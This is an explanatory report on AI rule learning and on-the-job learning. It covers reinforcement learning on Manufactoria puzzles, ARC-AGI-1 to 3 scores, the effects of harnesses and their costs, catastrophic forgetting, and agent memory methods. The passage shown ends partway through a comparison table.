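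Clearer evidence comes from DELTA, a set of programming problems that Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, giving it a new programming language and new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, a small model had to write programs that accept only tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. The model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

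Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, which allowed the model to begin learning, and later rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, the model solved less than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, eventually reaching 100 per cent on the test puzzles. The jump resembles the one in modular addition, although here the model was learning from its own attempts.

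The 12,800 failures across the test puzzles suggest an average success rate below about 0.02 per cent although, as a sceptic could point out, 128 failures don't prove that success was impossible. But a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so almost nothing it writes is new in the strictest sense, and by that standard the sceptics could never be wrong. A practical limit on the number of attempts makes more sense, particularly for work. An employee who produced one good report in 5,000, and couldn't identify it, would not count as able to write reports.

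Sun and colleagues also found that the same method failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. On problems about simulating bouncing balls, a model that had practised separate skills could often combine them, passing 60 to 70 per cent of some combined problems, but it passed almost none that called for a qualitatively different solution. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study in mathematics, also found almost no success on problems that required a new strategy.

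### When reinforcement learning adds something new

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether models can combine skills, such as reversing a word and then doubling each letter. As Qu (2026) recounts in *Primitives and Paths*, Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions like these, then used reinforcement learning to teach them unseen combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the same approach failed unless the model had first seen some two-part examples, after which it extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Similarly, in *Composition-RL* (2026), a small model scored 69 per cent on three-part problems after practice that included two-part problems, compared with 40 per cent after practice without them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that training on a number game carried over to larger problems and to solutions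 with an unfamiliar structure.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, partly reconciled the two camps by finding that reinforcement learning works best on problems just beyond what a model can already do. To control all the training data, they trained small models from scratch on arithmetic stories that needed 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems within that range improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 and also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations.

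In the same experiments, the model needed some earlier examples from a new setting, but a small share of easy ones was enough. Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied how much of the early training data used a second story setting, and included only the simplest problems in that setting. Later reinforcement learning there failed when the share was 0.1 per cent or less, but at 1 per cent it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

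Qu sorts such results by what the base model can do before reinforcement learning begins. The table puts this in plain terms.

| Before training, the model can do | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Each step, and sometimes the whole problem | Success becomes more frequent |
| Each step, but almost never the whole problem | A new combination, provided that some attempts earn a reward |
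| Not even the separate steps | Little, until other training supplies the missing steps |

In Qu's tests on three small models, some could do every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for them to start learning. Cai and colleagues tried a similar approach on real mathematics problems. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to only 20 problems near the edge of its ability, then applied reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The stronger model's solutions may have supplied the new ideas, so this is better evidence that a few examples can help a lot than that models can do without them.

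### What it means to learn a new rule

The strongest evidence that a model has learned a rule is success on cases it has never seen, together with an explanation of how it computes the answer. Researchers have both for the modular addition network, but mostly only the first for large language models, and there the success is partial. A model may solve a problem with new numbers but fail when an irrelevant sentence is added, or solve longer problems but not ones that need a different method. It is therefore more useful to ask how far a rule extends than whether the model "really" has it. People's rules have limits too. For example, someone who adds easily in base 10 may struggle in base 9.

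Rules and data are only partly opposed, because models learn their rules from data. Nanda and colleagues found that, given enough training sums, the network learned to handle unseen ones without the long delay, so more data made the rule easier to find. Whether a model learns a rule depends on whether training pushes it beyond storing the examples, as weight decay did for the small network. Reinforcement learning also needs data. The model that mastered Manufactoria produced its own, making roughly 346,000 attempts (768 per training step) before its breakthrough, which a verifier marked.

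The demand for new logic does point to a real weakness, which is that training takes so much practice. A new payroll clerk can learn a company's overtime rule from a manager's explanation and three old payslips, but no employer could provide a model with 346,000 marked attempts at it. The model would have to learn the rule from its context, as it can with off-by-one addition. It is unclear how well it would handle a rule unlike any it has seen before, which the ARC-AGI puzzles test, and whether it would still have the rule the following week.

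## Can AI work out the rules of an unfamiliar situation?

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well people and AI systems work out rules that nobody has explained to them. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, runs the current ones. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The leading models all scored below 1 per cent at first, but by September one had scored 99.9 per cent and needed fewer moves than a typical successful player. The result depended heavily on the harness (the software around the model), and the games are much more clearly defined than a job.

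### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet argues that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skill, which is different from skill itself. A chess program may beat every human player because its developers gave it millions of practice games, so its victories are poor evidence of how quickly it could learn anything else. As the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts, he proposed a formal measure in 2019. In simplified form, it is the average over many tasks of

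difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

Difficulty of generalisation is how much new cases differ from those the learner has practised on. Prior knowledge is what the learner already knows that is relevant, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Suppose three payroll clerks master the same procedure, which has a difficulty of 10 in invented units.

| Clerk | Prior knowledge | Experience needed | Efficiency |
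|---|---|---|---|
| Quick beginner | 2 | 3 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2.0 |
| Slow beginner | 2 | 18 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 |
| Clerk from a similar job | 18 | 2 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 |

The clerk from a similar job needs the fewest examples but arrived with most of the skill, so this clerk learns no more efficiently than the slow beginner. An employer might still hire that clerk first. The quick beginner has the advantage when past experience doesn't help. This often happens in the first week of a new job, when the software is unfamiliar, the office has unwritten rules, and there are few examples to learn from.

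Nobody can calculate this measure for a large language model, because nobody knows how much of its training data bears on a given task. Chollet instead designed tasks that require very little prior knowledge. They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple counting and the idea that objects persist. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), children typically have this knowledge before age four.

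### How ARC-AGI-1 and 2 work

Each puzzle in the first two versions usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker then sees a new input and has two attempts to produce the correct output. In the invented puzzle below, which is much smaller than a real one, each input is a row of cells and each output is a single cell.

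| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, red, blue, red | red |
| Example 2 | blue, green, green, blue, green | green |
| Example 3 | yellow, blue, yellow, yellow, red | yellow |
| Test | green, red, red, blue, red, green | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be to answer red every time, copy the first cell, copy the last cell, or choose the most common colour. The second example rules out answering red and copying the first cell, and the third rules out copying the last. That leaves the most common colour, so the answer is red.

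Real puzzles use ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. A person takes about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle in ARC-AGI-1. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which came out in 2025, often combine several rules and take about five minutes. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help with new puzzles.

General-purpose language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5 per cent in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Then o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which share the format of the test puzzles but not their rules.

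By the end of 2025, Chollet and his colleagues suspected that developers had trained models on a lot of data similar to ARC-AGI's puzzles. Testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the puzzle grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or which colour each number stood for. Yet in its reasoning, the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. The researchers took this as strong evidence that it had been trained on ARC data, although they couldn't tell whether Google had included the data deliberately or how much it had helped.

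A developer could gain an advantage without obtaining the secret puzzles. A model could write new puzzles in the same style, solve them and train on the solutions that a program had checked, repeating this millions of times. The secret puzzles would then be more familiar to the model. In Chollet's formula, such training reduces the difficulty of generalisation and increases experience, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence.

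CompressARC, a much smaller system that Chollet and colleagues describe, works without that advantage. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone. It solved 20 per cent of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which is far below o3's score but required almost no experience.

### Games with no instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) emphasises that players aren't told the rules or the goal. They have to experiment to find out what each key does, work out what counts as winning, and use what they have learned on harder levels. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also checked that a program pressing keys at random for a million steps couldn't complete any level after the easy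 first one.

Only 25 of the 135 games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its annual competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public games should be of limited help.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. For each completed level,

level score = (human baseline ÷ moves used)².

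A player who takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25 per cent for the level. Later levels count for more, and the credit for beating the baseline is capped. Suppose a game has five levels, weighted from 1 to 5, and the baseline for each is 20 moves. An AI finishes the first level in 20 moves and the next two in 40 each, then gets stuck. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 15 per cent, even though it completed three of the five levels.

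To set the baseline, ARC Prize invited 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where ten people tried each game. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of the ten had finished.

ARC Prize's statement that "humans score 100%" means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. That figure is a better standard for comparing AI with an average person, although it would probably be lower on the harder private games.

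### What went wrong in the spring

ARC Prize gave frontier AI's score as 0.26 per cent when it launched the games on 25 March. The technical paper on the games lists launch scores of 0.10 to 0.50 per cent for four leading models.

In May, ARC Prize's staff analysed 160 replays of two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures. The most frequent was that a model identified what a move did but didn't derive a general rule from it. In one game, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to copy a target picture. Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two.

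Models also mistook the games for ones from their training data, such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted moves playing it that way. Prior knowledge can therefore hinder a learner when a new situation looks like an old one, and the bookkeeper with an unusual financial year would have the same problem.

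The third failure was completing a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while relying on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the theory prevented the model from making progress. An employer could similarly be wrong to assume that a new worker who prepared one correct payslip understood the procedure.

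When it failed, Opus 4.7 tended to settle too quickly on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often came up with the right one but kept generating others and didn't act on it.

### How the scores rose

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2 per cent (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent in one that used OpenAI's own features (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The December scores in the table come from results ARC Prize released on the 4th, which Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

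| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July or August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

In the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Models that understood how a game worked usually played it about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought an AI that eventually solved a game would need much more exploration.

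Astra also invented a notation for keeping track of the games. One of its plans, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists in order the changes it intended to make to two mechanisms, each identified by its colour number. Another note records the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faces and that the player is carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. It describes them as shorthand, not a full programming language.

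In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added others for fighting guards and predicting the patrols' movements. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened. In the spring, models had failed to turn their observations into general rules, but in this test Astra wrote such rules down and tested them.

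Astra did this with frozen weights, so an AI can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game without retraining. However, developers had half a year in which they could have trained their models on similar games, as they seem to have done with the earlier puzzles. The differences between the public and private games make this less of a concern but don't rule out such training.

### Why the two harnesses give such different scores

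A reasoning model writes private notes before it answers. When ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard harness discarded these notes after every move. The model could still see its past moves and its brief comments on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

OpenAI changed both of these settings. Its harness kept the private reasoning and replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced only about a sixth as much text. The original settings may also have caused some of GPT-5.5's failures in the spring, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move will struggle to build on what it has discovered.

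Astra's results suggest that keeping the reasoning mattered more than increasing the amount of reasoning. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on the reasoning effort testers set. In the provider's harness, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even "none".

The standard score squares efficiency, so a model that completed every level with 26 per cent more moves than the baseline would score about 63 per cent, as Astra did. Astra's score therefore doesn't mean that it failed more than a third of the games.

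ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and it also tests whether a model can choose which information to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed this way. The provider's harness tests the model with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer would use. The result from the provider's harness matters more for replacing a worker, since no employer has to use a harness that discards the model's reasoning.

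Some harnesses make the test unfair, however. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder, accepts general settings available to every customer, but not a harness built for these games or containing knowledge of their format. An experiment in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper shows why. Researchers built a harness while working with three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another.

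In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues use a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. That is a sensible way to learn rules, but there is reason for caution about their score of about 99% because it comes from the public games, which anyone could study while designing a harness. They also reran some games with a stronger model and kept the better result.

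### The cost compared with paying a person

Astra's run in the provider's harness cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That is about $13 per attempt before the bonus. Even if people completed only half of the games they tried, each completed game would cost about $31, less than a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

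Astra therefore needed less experience than people but much more money. Chollet's measure counts experience, whereas an employer also has to consider the price. ARC Prize adds that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity, but what employers pay for human work is wages.

The competition entries show that the cost can be much lower, since entrants have to run their systems offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, and that four teams passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model had the highest ARC-AGI-2 score, 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner.

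Another entry, which Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using one graphics processor for nine hours. It runs on an open-source language model and never trains on the test games. Each agent tries a few moves to test an idea about the rules, then records the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out in its own files, which remain available when the context fills up.

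People had designed these systems for the competition, so some of the credit belongs to the designers' knowledge of the format. But Tufa Labs, which won an earlier prize in the same competition, reported that its model did worse with hand-made tools than when left to improvise, according to ARC Prize (2026).

### What the games leave untested

ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have a narrow format, with deterministic and closed-ended mechanics and goals. In a deterministic game, the same move in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful experiment can show what a key does. At work, one customer may accept an explanation that another rejects, and it may take dozens of cases to tell a rule from chance.

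The games are closed-ended, meaning that each level has a definite winning state. The player has to discover that state, but the game moves on to the next level as soon as the player reaches it. By contrast, a new clerk who files a report may hear nothing for months, and then learn only that an auditor has found a mistake. The games also don't change while the player thinks, and nobody else takes part. In an office, colleagues change things while a new employee is thinking, but the employee can also ask them how something works, which is often the fastest way to learn a rule.

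These differences may help explain why GPT-6 Astra played the games almost perfectly in September yet fell short of Epoch's standard for employees in October. Working out how a closed system behaves is only part of understanding what a manager wants. A game also lasts minutes, so it can't show whether an AI would remember a rule after weeks of other work. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, may not fill these gaps. ARC Prize plans to release it in early 2027 and, according to Faisal, wants it to test whether AI can create new ideas.

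Mistakes also matter less in a game. A player can undo a move or restart a level, and every wasted move counts the same in the score, whether it was harmless or disastrous. A payroll clerk who tried an unfamiliar button to see what it did might pay 300 people the wrong amount.

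## Can AI keep what it learns on the job?

An employee has to remember next month what a manager explained today. The weights of most commercial AI systems stay fixed during use, so agents keep lessons mainly by writing them down. Written lessons last, and other agents can use them, but agents still learn much less from experience than they could. In a June 2026 test on series of related problems, the best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. Researchers have built models that change their own weights as they work, though few products do this yet.

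### Patel's attempt to train an AI editor

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he interviews AI researchers, Dwarkesh Patel argued that this problem would keep AI out of most jobs. He said he had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools from language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models' work 5 out of 10, and it didn't get better with practice. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience liked and improving how they worked. With a model, he could only rewrite the instructions.

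Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next one, who has never played either. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Models did improve within a session. After Patel had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, a model's suggestions for the next one became useful, but the model lost this feel for his style when the session ended. Summaries of a session preserved only part of what the model had learned. Anthropic's coding agent would often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

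He predicted that if AI progress stopped there, less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job on the spot as easily as a person does.

The saxophone comparison works best for skills that people can't put into words, such as a feel for which clip will be popular. It works less well for a payroll clerk, who learns many things that can be stated in a sentence, such as which department always submits its overtime late.

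### Is the gap only one of degree?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. In his view, models learn less than people from each attempt (they have lower sample efficiency) and are worse at checking their own work reliably enough to learn from the result. He considered these to be differences of degree, and models were improving at both.

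Even a difference of degree can determine whether an employer can use a system. The Manufactoria result, for example, took a huge number of practice attempts.

Greenblatt also doubted that learning was usually the main obstacle. Models in 2025 failed at programming tasks that took a person three hours, and those tasks don't require months of experience at a company. He thought some ordinary retraining would probably fix Patel's transcript problem, but no company had made that easy for customers.

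Another reply came from someone who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job like a human by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research needed to achieve this.

Patel has since moved towards that view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had previously thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Although he now expected the gap to close sooner, he maintained eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), that missing learning abilities still hold current models back. He said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video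 editor".

### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious way to make a lesson last is to train the model on it, but training on new material can destroy what the model already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An invented network with only two weights, p and q, can illustrate this. It predicts that an order will take p days to arrive, plus q more if it is going abroad. Domestic orders actually take one day and foreign orders take four.

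Training on domestic orders sets p to 1 and leaves q at its starting value of 0. Suppose the developer then trains the network only on foreign orders. At first it predicts p + q = 1 day for them, three days too short. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so the training algorithm raises both equally until they add up to 4. The network now predicts foreign orders correctly, but its prediction for domestic orders has risen from the correct 1 day to 2.5 days.

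| Stage | p | q | Domestic prediction | Foreign prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After domestic orders | 1 | 0 | 1 day | 1 day |
| After ordinary training on foreign orders | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 days | 4 days |
| After training that protects p | 1 | 3 | 1 day | 4 days |

The last row shows that the network had room for both facts. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), is the classic way to reach it. While the network learns task B, the algorithm minimises

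loss on B + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)².

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ\* is its value after task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters overall. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the answers on task A depend on that weight. The formula acts like springs that pull the weights back to their old values, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. In the example, F is positive for p and zero for q, because domestic predictions don't use q. Only changes to p are penalized, so training ends at p = 1 and q = 3.

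Kirkpatrick and colleagues used this method to teach one network a series of Atari games, although it didn't play as well as separate networks would have. The method also protects outdated knowledge. If domestic deliveries slow to two days, the penalty still pulls p towards 1. With equal weight on the new data and the penalty, p would settle at 1.5, which is wrong for both the old service and the new one.

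Another remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, which requires keeping them. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that does this with experience from its own use. The paper cites evidence that large language models forget too, and that larger ones forget more.

### Other obstacles to updating a model in use

Besides forgetting new facts, models can have trouble using them. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another. The models could easily recite a new fact but were less able to use it. Varied examples helped them answer unseen questions more than repetition did, so someone has to produce the variations. Some models that no longer gave the right answer still assigned it a raised probability, so forgetting was not always complete.

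Retraining also invalidates earlier checks. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in a deployed model is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Safety reviews, benchmark results and integration tests apply only to the exact set of weights that was tested. If a bank's model changed every night, the bank could not rely on last month's tests, and its staff might not know which lesson had caused a new mistake.

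Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so this claim partly reflects what he hopes to achieve.

### Keeping everything in the context

The simplest way to avoid retraining is to keep the same session running. Keeping a fuller record can help a great deal, as it did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considered whether a model could hold an employee's first six months in its context, without any need to change its weights.

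Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. Someone who read 250 words a minute for that long would read 15 million words, or roughly 20 million word fragments, which is twenty times what a one-million-fragment context can hold. Patel estimates that an hour of video takes about a million fragments, so a job that involves watching a screen for 1,000 hours would need a billion.

A model also stores its context very inefficiently. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each fragment it reads. At that rate, 20 million fragments would need 6.4 terabytes. In training, the same model stored about 0.075 bits per fragment, some 35 million times less. That compression loses most of the detail, but it also helps a model learn general patterns.

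Longer contexts may not help enough even if they become cheap to run. One commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, who favoured this approach and had worked on it for almost three years, conceded that the first few examples in a context help a lot but later ones add little.

### Measuring what experience adds

A strong model can do well on its fortieth task without having learned anything from the first 39. To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh each time. They defined

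gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15 out of the 60 points available, or 25 per cent.

The benchmark covers six fields, including programming, sales forecasting and disease outbreaks. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Some prices are in dollars and others in cents, and a column called "vrf" records whether a review is verified. An agent that remembers these details needs fewer queries to answer later questions. The table compares systems built on the same two models.

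| Model | Way of keeping experience | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with automatic summaries | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model updates | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a playbook revised after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
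| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model updates | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the full context works better than special memory systems. For GPT-5.4, however, Mem0 did just as well, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. The test also favors full context, because each series contains at most 90 problems. Over a year of work, the context would fill up, and the AI would have to rely on some form of notes or retrieval. Asawa and colleagues did not test methods that change the weights.

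### Writing notes and looking things up

In retrieval, the harness stores documents or records of past work outside the model, searches them for passages that match the current problem, and adds those passages to the context. This makes a large archive usable, but the agent has to know what to look for. With notes, the agent also decides what lesson to take from a past case and writes it down.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much agents' own notes add to retrieval. Their agents handled 97 simulated customer requests at a bank and could search about 700 policy documents. Each agent attempted every request four times. After each attempt, it wrote a rule for handling such situations, which it could look up next time. Mistral Large's average success rate was 1.6 times that of retrieval alone when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times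 when it was also given the correct actions after a failure. With the same corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent.

Those are large gains, but the agents were handling the same requests again, sometimes after seeing the solution. If Sonnet 5 did as well on its first attempts as it did without memory, it succeeded in about 45 per cent of its later ones. A person with the answer in a notebook would probably do better. The experiment shows that agents can keep and apply a correction, but it gives little evidence about whether a lesson from one request helps with a different one. The three researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

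Deciding what to write down is hard because an agent can't know which facts will matter later. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes "dreaming", in which Claude uses idle time to review its records and correct and reorganise its notes. Anthropic's definition of agent memory excludes any change to the weights, as 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) explains. Patel uses "dreaming" for something more ambitious, in which a model would build a simulation of its work, practise in it and update its weights.

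Newer models seem to take better notes. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports how several Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red. Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded almost everything, filled 413 files and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans, strategies and tested rules, and won four. Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game. The newer models are also better players, so better notes can't explain all of the improvement. One run shows the effect of notes more clearly. Claude had noted the wrong position for a building and kept walking in circles. During dreaming, it compared the note with the original record and corrected it, and it later got through that part of the game.

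Claude Opus 5 met 61 per cent of the marking criteria on 25 questions about company documents when it had a wiki it could search, and 53 per cent with search alone, according to a Korean summary of the research, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance. The wiki brought no clear benefit where a single document usually held the answer, though it still took computing time to build and maintain.

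Some products already have this kind of memory. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a more recent benchmark, cites OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, carry useful context from one chat to the next.

### Putting the lesson into the weights

Test-time training lets a model adjust some of its weights while it reads, by learning to predict the text as it did in pretraining. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compress a long text into the weights instead of holding all of it in working memory. On a text of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the model ran 2.7 times as fast as an ordinary one and predicted the text about as well. It was much worse at finding a specific detail in a long text, which matters in jobs that depend on exact figures. The updates normally apply only to the current text, so the method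 lets a model handle a longer session but doesn't by itself give it lasting memory.

SEAL, from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, aims for lasting changes. The model learns to write its own training material:

1. It reads a new passage and writes several versions of study notes, for example lists of what follows from the passage.
2. For each version, the system trains a copy of the model on those notes.
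3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of notes that produced the best answers.

A small model answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly after training directly on a passage, and 47.0 per cent after training on SEAL's notes. Training on notes by GPT-4.1, which was a much stronger model, gave 46.3 per cent. So a model can learn how to teach itself, a form of self-programming that harness editing doesn't provide. But SEAL needed questions with known answers to find out which notes worked, and managers rarely give new employees such tests. The model also got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as SEAL added more, so SEAL didn't solve catastrophic forgetting.

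Self-distillation removes the need for a test. At the end of a long session, the model with the whole session in its context acts as the teacher. A copy without that context is trained to make the same predictions, so it behaves as if it remembered the session. Patel points out that this gives the copy feedback on every word fragment instead of one score for the whole task. But the copy can't learn more than the teacher picked up, and it will also learn the teacher's misunderstandings.

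*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz and colleagues at Google, goes further and redesigns the network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Some parts change with almost every piece of text and others only rarely, so a fast part can pick up today's instructions while a slow part retains general knowledge. Their experimental model, Hope, did better than standard designs of similar size at predicting text and at finding details in long documents. The models were small and the tests were short, and it is unknown whether the design would preserve a colleague's advice for six months.

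The model behind Cursor Tab, a commercial product that suggests edits to programmers, does update its weights from use. According to Patel, it learns from more than 400 million requests a day by predicting which suggestions people will accept. It learns the same skill from all its users, whereas a model learning one company's habits would have only a tiny fraction of that data.

### Which route suits a worker

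No current method does everything an employer would want. The table compares the methods on whether a lesson lasts, helps with other tasks, and can be corrected or copied.

| Route | Lasts? | Helps with other tasks? | Easy to correct? | Easy to copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Until the session ends or the context fills up | Often, within the session | Yes, though the old text stays in view | Yes, but each copy has to process it all |
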